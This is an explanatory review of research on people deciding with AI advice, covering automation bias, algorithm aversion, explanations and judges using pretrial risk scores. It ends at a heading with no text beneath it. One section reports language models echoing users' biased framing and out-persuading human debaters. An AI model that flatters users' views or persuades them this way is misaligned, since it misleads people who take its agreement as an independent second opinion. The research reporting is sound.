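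Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, show that combining human and AI answers can add little when the AI is more accurate than the people. On 952 test questions covering knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of several people 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have given about 78% accuracy. The best rule for choosing between them, based on how confident each was, reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have caught more of the AI's mistakes.

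### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can learn where an AI tends to fail if they find out which of its answers were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants received outcome feedback, meaning the correct answers as they worked, in only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. A typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback.

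Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference to synergy. Berger and colleagues later found that the result depended on feedback. Synergy was positive when explanations came with feedback (0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48) and negative when they came without it (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes and learn when the AI is reliable. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations.

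These results are correlational because none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the ones that gave it may have had better results for other reasons. All 24 effect sizes with both explanations and feedback come from four papers. In one of these, Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants, which may itself have made synergy easier to achieve. The direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, but four papers are too few for a firm conclusion.

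All 370 effect sizes also come from laboratory or online settings. Participants can see the right answer seconds after each decision, whereas a welfare office may wait months to learn whether a claim was fraudulent, if it ever does. People learn much less from late or unreliable feedback.

### Has stronger AI changed the pattern?

Stronger AI has not changed the average pattern so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the original meta-analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) had given a reason to expect improvement by pointing out that the original meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among its 2022–23 studies. The newer results don't continue that trend, but they don't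 show that synergy has worsened either, since the old and new intervals overlap.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update tested the AI alone, so the synergy figure is based on a small part of the evidence. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. A second agent, built on another company's model, found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers, but the human checks were small. In an exploratory analysis, synergy was higher when people and AI did different parts of the task, which fits the idea that each should do what it does better.

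The best recent evidence that people and AI can do better together comes from studying conversations between them. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, and together they did better than either. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't simply copying it.

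Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to 1,621 people from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. These participants received a fixed recommendation with an explanation and couldn't ask about it. Most risk scores resemble this kind of recommendation. Whenever the AI was wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Being able to question an AI may help people catch its mistakes, but the people who could do so also had different tasks and different AI systems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of conversation.

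Other recent results are less favourable. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a tournament to predict how new ventures would fare, combining the predictions of the best human forecaster and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was no better than using the model's alone. The predictions were combined afterwards, and the human and the model never worked together.

GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are well behind the models now on sale, and peer review delays published results further. Newer models will probably make augmentation easier because their advice will be better. Synergy may become rarer on questions with fixed answers, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes for people to correct and does better alone on more tasks.

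### What an institution may infer

A provider that tested its product on the hotel reviews could truthfully advertise that it raises staff accuracy from 55% to 69%, without telling the buyer that the software alone scores 73%. Evidence that staff do better with the AI than without it is not evidence that they do better than the AI alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* observes that in many studies, people did better with AI advice mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were, and they could have improved by always following it. In such cases, there would be little reason to involve a person if accuracy were all that mattered.

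Institutions often have reasons besides accuracy to keep a person involved. The law may require a person to decide, in which case the relevant test is augmentation, meaning whether people do better with AI than without it. A person may also be worth keeping to catch a few disastrous errors, even if they introduce several minor ones. Most of the experiments counted every mistake equally, so they could not detect this benefit. An institution that keeps staff for this reason should check whether they catch the disastrous errors.

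In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro warns that many organisations may be overestimating how well their current systems work. An institution can check this by comparing the performance of staff alone, the AI alone and staff with the AI on a sample of cases with known outcomes. Testing the AI alone takes almost no extra work, because the software has usually scored the cases already.

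## Why do people follow bad advice and reject good advice?

The same people often follow bad advice and reject good advice. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation presented as coming from machine learning. The researchers had chosen the recommendations themselves and made a third of them bad. Specialists had rated each drug for each patient from 0 (worst choice) to 1 (best).

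| Advice | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Right | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Right and wrong together | 0.356 |

Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667. The clinicians followed at most about 38% of the right recommendations, because following more would have raised their score on those cases. Yet wrong recommendations made their choices significantly worse than no advice at all, and they were about as confident in these choices as in the others. Each recommendation carried the name of a different model, so the clinicians couldn't learn how reliable the advice was. This makes their caution reasonable but doesn't explain why the bad advice misled them.

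### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information, or to miss what the machine does not flag. It leads to two kinds of error, which psychologists first studied in aviation. An error of commission is acting on a wrong prompt. In one flight-simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. People can also miss a problem because no prompt appeared, which is called an error of omission. In another simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. When it failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer noticed the conflict than when they did the job by hand.

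Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
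|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap overstates the harm from bad advice, because part of it is the loss of good advice. Still, very experienced radiologists would be unlikely to misread more than half of such images unaided.

### Attention and the cost of checking

Checking a system that is usually right rarely uncovers a mistake. Suppose a check takes five minutes and one recommendation in 100 is wrong. A caseworker would then spend more than eight hours on checks for each mistake, and might still miss it. Research on automation in cockpits and control rooms found that people monitored a system less well when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, and that practice did not fix the problem. One name for this is "learned carelessness".

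A few good results are apparently not enough to make people check an AI's work less well. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the next seven.

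The same experiment tested whether extra work makes people less likely to reject advice. To reject a figure, half the workers only had to mark it as wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct one. Those with the extra work accepted more wrong figures, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The extra work made people more accepting in general, but no better at telling right figures from wrong ones. An office that demands a written reason for every override, but none for agreeing, creates the same imbalance. This could improve decisions if the system is very accurate, but would make them worse if it is poor.

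Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the accounting rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers made no difference, perhaps because they were already trying or because the bonus was only 75 pence.

Beck and colleagues found that workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which gave suspicious workers an advantage. This result doesn't imply that an institution should choose sceptics to review a system that is right 95% of the time.

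### Anchors and defaults

Seeing advice first can pull a person's own estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. In a classic experiment described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Unlike the number on the wheel, an AI's estimate usually carries some information, so moving towards it isn't necessarily a mistake, but people move towards bad estimates too. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people anchored more strongly on AI advice when they had less time.

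A recommendation can also change what people choose without changing what they believe. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who treats the recommendation as a default and finds mistakes especially painful after departing from it. People may react this way because they fear an audit or blame, or because they feel losses more keenly than gains.

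Suppose a caseworker can refuse a claim, the safe choice, or pay it, the risky one. Refusing an honest claim does harm *c*₁ and paying a fraudulent one does harm *c*₂. The caseworker should pay if the probability of fraud is no higher than

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is 4, the limit is 20%. Now suppose that the system recommends refusal, and that paying a fraudulent claim against its advice costs the caseworker an extra *d*. The limit falls to

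*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*).

With *d* at 5, the threshold for refusing a claim is 10%. A caseworker who has read the file, considered the recommendation and put the chance of fraud at 15% would therefore refuse the claim, although paying it is better for the institution. The caseworker's own knowledge of the case is wasted, and training in interpreting scores would not help, because the caseworker has interpreted the score correctly.

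McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that such a system should recommend the safe choice less often, or make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding a recommendation loses some information, but it also removes the penalty for disagreeing. These results come from a mathematical model, and its assumption about that penalty may fit some offices better than others.

### Aversion after a visible mistake

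People can also reject an algorithm's advice because they have seen it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to forecast how well real business-school students had done, using their application files. First, some participants saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and learned the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

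The model's forecasts would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model than people who had not. Their confidence in the model averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had neither seen its forecasts nor made their own. People made larger mistakes than the model did, but seeing those mistakes did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

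Across five such studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better. As a group, the 741 were still less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only the people who had seen the model do better, this remained true in three of the four studies with a comparison group. In the fourth, the difference could have been due to chance.

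Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. The true weight was 164. People moved 45% of the way to the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they believed it came from other people. They also relied more on advice they believed was algorithmic when forecasting songs' chart positions and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked researchers to predict the attraction result, and the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

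### What reconciles the two

The main difference is whether participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues' participants had not. Neither had the comparison groups in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, which either preferred the model to the human or were roughly indifferent. People seem to start out willing to use an algorithm and become unwilling once they see it err.

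People are also more willing to let an algorithm replace someone else's judgment than their own. When Logg and colleagues asked people to stake a bonus on an airline-traffic forecast, 88% chose an algorithm's forecast over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Expertise makes people hold more strongly to their own views. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the general public.

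Whether people prefer advice from AI also depends on the kind of decision. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need for personal treatment (a standardised difference of 0.27). If either condition was missing, they preferred a person (−0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasts as an example where people prefer AI and skin cancer diagnosis as one where they prefer a person. A recruiter may consider the ranking of CVs impersonal while the applicants consider it very personal. The meta-analysis also found that attitudes were more favourable to AI than behaviour was, which is another reason not to measure reliance with a survey.

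People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, so participants should have abandoned their own guesses almost entirely. They moved only 34% of the way toward the advice, although this was further than they moved when the advice came from a single person.

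A single tool can therefore cause both problems. In the fraud example from the first section, most flags fall on honest claims. Caseworkers discover these mistakes when they investigate, and may come to dismiss the flags even though flagged claims are far more likely to be fraudulent than claims picked at random. They rarely discover fraud that the tool missed, so they don't learn to distrust it when it leaves a claim unflagged.

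### What language models add

A risk score contains little that could persuade the person reading it, but a language model can write a fluent argument for any answer, including a wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident prose makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. A direct test would need to give people the same wrong answer in both fluent and plain form.

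Recent trials show that people follow incorrect advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, summarised by NEJM Clinician, reports a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the ChatGPT suggestions offered to one group. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training. Because the trial compared bad advice with good advice, it can't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done without AI.

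Language models also tend to go along with what the user already thinks. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports that six models diagnosed markedly less accurately when simulated patients described their symptoms in a biased way. Conversation without the bias made little difference. If a caseworker tells a model that a claim looks suspicious and the model agrees, it may be doing little more than repeating the caseworker's view. The caseworker is likely to take the agreement as a second opinion and grow more confident.

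The models are also very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and competed for cash prizes. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

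The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In an office, such long answers would take a lot of work to check, because every claim needs verifying. But the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade people on matters of opinion, and staff normally use a model that has no such instruction.

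Researchers also do not find over-reliance everywhere they look for it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments.

### Do explanations help?

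The most popular remedy is to explain the system's recommendations, but the results are mixed. In the antidepressant experiment, Jacobs and colleagues paired the incorrect recommendations with different kinds of explanation.

| What clinicians saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| With an empty explanation | 0.311 |
| With four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
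| With relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |

The empty explanation said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The version with four facts was simple and readable, like the explanations many products offer, and it was the only one with a score significantly below that of clinicians without advice. However, the experiment did not show a significant difference between wrong advice with the four facts and wrong advice with no explanation. It therefore shows that explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but not that they added to the harm. Explanations also made no significant difference when the advice was right.

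A language model can give a longer explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

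Some of this gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it had no significant effect in an analysis limited to cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. The format also takes longer to read, averaging 189 words per case, three times the length of the plain diagnosis.

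Radiologists did no better with an AI's list of five possible diagnoses than with no AI, even though doctors are taught to make such lists to avoid settling on one answer too early. When the diagnosis at the top of the list was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% when a plain diagnosis was wrong. The comparison is rough because the AI's diagnoses were wrong on different cases in the two formats, but it doesn't support the idea that showing alternatives makes people more critical.

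These results fit the meta-analysis in the previous section, in which explanations by themselves did not improve synergy. An explanation helps only if it lets the reader spot a mistake, which requires the reader to know something that the explanation can contradict.

### Confidence, pauses and practice

Showing how confident an AI is in each case can help people judge when to trust it without making their decisions more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), where people predicted strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Participants adjusted their trust to the stated confidence, but when the AI was unsure, they usually had no better answer of their own. A confidence display is therefore most promising where staff know things the system doesn't, and only if the stated confidence matches how often the system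 is right.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this with online participants who were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals. One group decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

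A 30-second pause on each of the 300 proposals a day in the earlier lending example would add up to two and a half hours. Requiring staff to decide before they see the AI's advice would take even longer, because they would have to work through every case as if there were no AI, losing most of the time it saves. The re-arrest experiment in the second section showed that deciding first also does not reliably help people tell good advice from bad. An institution could limit the extra work by requiring a first decision only in a sample of cases, or in those where mistakes do the most harm.

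Training can include examples of the system getting things wrong. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. Results from aviation studies differ on whether training reduces errors of commission or of omission. Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that showing staff the system's mistakes may also make them reject its good advice, so a trial of such training has to count both how often staff follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

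Letting people adjust an algorithm's answer is the remedy for aversion with the clearest support. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst and colleagues) found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) replicated this result and found that also showing people how the model worked made no significant difference. Participants in these experiments could refuse to use the model. Staff who have to use a system may care less about being able to make small adjustments, and large adjustments could undo much of the system's accuracy.

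## What happened when courts gave judges risk scores?

Risk scores have changed some judges' decisions, but the best trial so far found no gain in accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home to await trial. The judge's task is mainly to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence, and if the defendant goes free, the records later show what happened. (Whether anyone's liberty should turn on such a prediction is a separate question.)

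### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system simple enough to work out by hand. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record, and leaves out race and gender. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 past cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, the initiative that helps courts use the tool. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide.

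Suppose a 21-year-old arrested for shoplifting has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists the points for each of these facts.

| Fact | Missing court | New offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
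| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One recent missed court date | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |

Fixed tables convert the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6 and the third to a yes-or-no warning flag.

Each jurisdiction turns the scores into recommendations using its own grid, which matches pairs of scores to conditions of release, such as monthly check-ins, as APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains. Officials often add exceptions, because someone with no record who is charged with a serious violent crime scores very low. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the local formula recommends either cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Two counties can therefore make opposite recommendations for the same defendant from identical scores. A county new to the PSA also has to draw up its grid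 before it knows how often local defendants with each score miss court.

Pretrial risk scores predict moderately well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an earlier review of six pretrial tools that found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who later missed court or reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did neither, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These tools put roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

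### What nobody can observe

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and jails the other 30. Of the 70, 14 miss court. The other 30 had no chance to miss court, so nobody knows how many of them the judge jailed needlessly. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for something the score leaves out, such as a gang tattoo. A comparison of judges with an algorithm can therefore depend mostly on what is assumed about the jailed defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) made this comparison in one city. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98% when the assumptions ranged from every jailed defendant behaving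 well to none doing so.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that randomising the advice avoids the problem. A court could, for example, pick 1,000 of 2,000 defendants at random and show the judge risk scores only for them.

| | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and came to court | 560 | 585 |
| Released and missed court | 140 | 135 |
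| Jailed, outcome unknown | 300 | 280 |

Because chance alone formed the two groups, each should contain about the same number of people who would come to court if released. Call that number *N*. The judge needlessly jailed *N* − 560 people without the score and *N* − 585 with it. Nobody knows *N*, but it cancels out of the comparison, so the score prevented 25 needless jailings. It also prevented five missed court dates, which makes 30 fewer errors in all. In general, if *C* is the number released who came to court and *M* the number released who did not, the change in errors is

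(*M*₁ − *M*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀),

where 1 marks the group with the score and 0 the group without it. The method requires that defendants not know whether the judge saw a score, since knowing might change how they behave.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County ran such a trial for two and a half years. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The percentages below follow from their counts. (They call the decision-maker a judge, although court commissioners hold these hearings in Dane County.)

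| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The judge agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases without having seen it, and seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The judge set cash bail about as often as before, but for somewhat different people. The judge's errors did not change significantly, whether measured by missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences, nor did they change significantly for any group by race or gender. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large undetected benefit is unlikely.

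One hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin suggests why. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The official in charge called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured the signature bond. If the score mostly settles close calls, it will change decisions without making them much more accurate, because neither choice is clearly better in those cases.

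Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder, because the PSA never decided a case by itself. Where the PSA would have set cash bail and the judge did not, the outcome is known. Where both would have set cash bail, the missing outcome doesn't affect the comparison, because the decision is the same. The outcome is missing and matters only where the judge set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, which happened in 7% to 9% of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate the best and worst results the PSA could have produced. The PSA would have set cash bail needlessly far more often than the judge, without a clear reduction in missed court dates or new offences.

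For missed court dates, the data favour the judge over the PSA alone if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent offences, they favour the judge if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as failing to set bail for someone who then commits one. Many people would consider a violent offence more than three times as bad as a needless cash bail, and for them the trial is inconclusive. The data did not favour the PSA alone at any weighting that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried.

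The best way they found to combine the judge and the PSA was to show it only when the scores were high and the violence flag was present. This would have cut the error rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. Cash bail does not always mean jail, since some defendants pay it. The county began supplying the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020, without waiting for the final results, according to Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019). Its justice council heard the trial's results in January 2024, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

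### Two studies that favour the algorithm

The best-known argument for algorithms in bail decisions is a simulation that Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018, using New York City records. They dealt with selective labels by using the random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and simulate jailing the ten with the highest predicted risk. They can then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the strict judge's 80. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

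Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the algorithm could have cut crime, which here mainly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They were too lenient with high-risk people on minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people on serious ones. The extra defendants jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of risk, not just from the riskiest. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, apparently because it was more consistent. Consistency is also the usual explanation for Meehl's results.

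These figures assume that the algorithm makes the decisions. According to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, the simulation also did not cover the size of bail. Rambachan's later analysis of the same New York data supports a narrower use of the algorithm. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes improved the results, but the effect of replacing all their decisions depended on how much weight each kind of error received.

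Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who already had defendants' risk scores between 2016 and 2020. The tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain. To separate skill from leniency, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared the results with those of releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in strictness would do as well as the algorithm on this test, so any difference in results comes from releasing different people.

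On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The two groups of judges had similar politics and experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. They differed in how they used information the tool did not consider. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from pretrial staff, which predict more. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another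 defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

### Why the results differ

The studies answer different questions.

| | Kleinberg and colleagues | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did judges see the algorithm's advice? | No | Yes | In half the cases |
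| Main outcome | Missed court dates | Missed dates or new arrests | Missed dates, new offences and violent offences separately |
| Algorithm compared with judges at | The same jailing or crime rate | The same release rate | The county's own, stricter setting |
| More accurate alone | Algorithm | Algorithm, for 90% of judges | Judge |

The last difference in method probably matters most. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of Dane County cases, while the judge set it in 25%. A stricter rule produces more false positives even if it ranks defendants equally well. The effect is greatest for violent offences. These were recorded in only about 5% of cases, so almost any cash bail counts as an error and the more lenient decision-maker looks more accurate. The trial therefore shows that the county's recommendations were too harsh by this standard, but not that the judge was better at telling risky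 defendants from safe ones. A more lenient grid might have done better with the same scores.

The sophistication of the software seems to matter less. The mid-Atlantic city used a simple points system that predicted nearly as well as a machine-learning model like the one Kleinberg and colleagues used. But the city had built and tested its tool on local defendants, while the PSA's points come from national data and may suit Dane County less well.

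Judges in the two places also had different opportunities to learn facts missing from the data. In the mid-Atlantic city, they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. In the Dane County hearing described above, both sides argued their case. A judge who hears more may have better reasons to override a score, although the mid-Atlantic results show that many judges use extra information badly.

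The studies don't conflict on whether advice helps. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges performed worse than the risk score even though they could see it. In Dane County, advice changed the judge's decisions without improving them. The gains that Kleinberg and colleagues estimated remain hypothetical for any court where judges keep the final say.

### Recommendations and blame

A recommendation can change decisions even when it gives the judge no new information. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending against money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk, whose risk levels judges could already see. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these defendants with high-risk ones, who had no such recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk cases.

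Some of that rise might have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the new policy told them to use them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases and, after allowing for the rest, put the effect of the recommendation at 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. Albright also found that decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though any judge could see that they were low-risk.

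The likely explanation is that judges take the blame when someone they release commits a crime, but share it with state officials if the state recommended release. McLaughlin and Spiess's model in the previous section predicts this kind of response, and Albright's results are consistent with it, although they don't measure judges' fear of blame directly. US immigration officers may have responded similarly. Their release rates fell by half after their software stopped recommending release, but its risk predictions changed at the same time.

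The officials who draw up the grid are therefore making bail policy. That can have good results. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more people after it adopted the PSA and related reforms, with no rise in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. But the county changed several policies together, so the scores may have contributed little to these results.

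### Scores at sentencing

At sentencing, judges legitimately consider more than risk, so departing from the score is not necessarily a mistake. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the tool changed judges' sentencing, but that they systematically departed from its recommendations. It found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment from the tool.

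Virginia's risk assessment tool scored young people as high-risk, but judges often treated youth as a reason for leniency. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, following the tool strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young. The judges' discretion therefore reduced the tool's benefits but protected young defendants from some of its harm. Discretion also led to racial disparities, with judges giving Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same risk score.

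### Tools that lawyers and judges ignored

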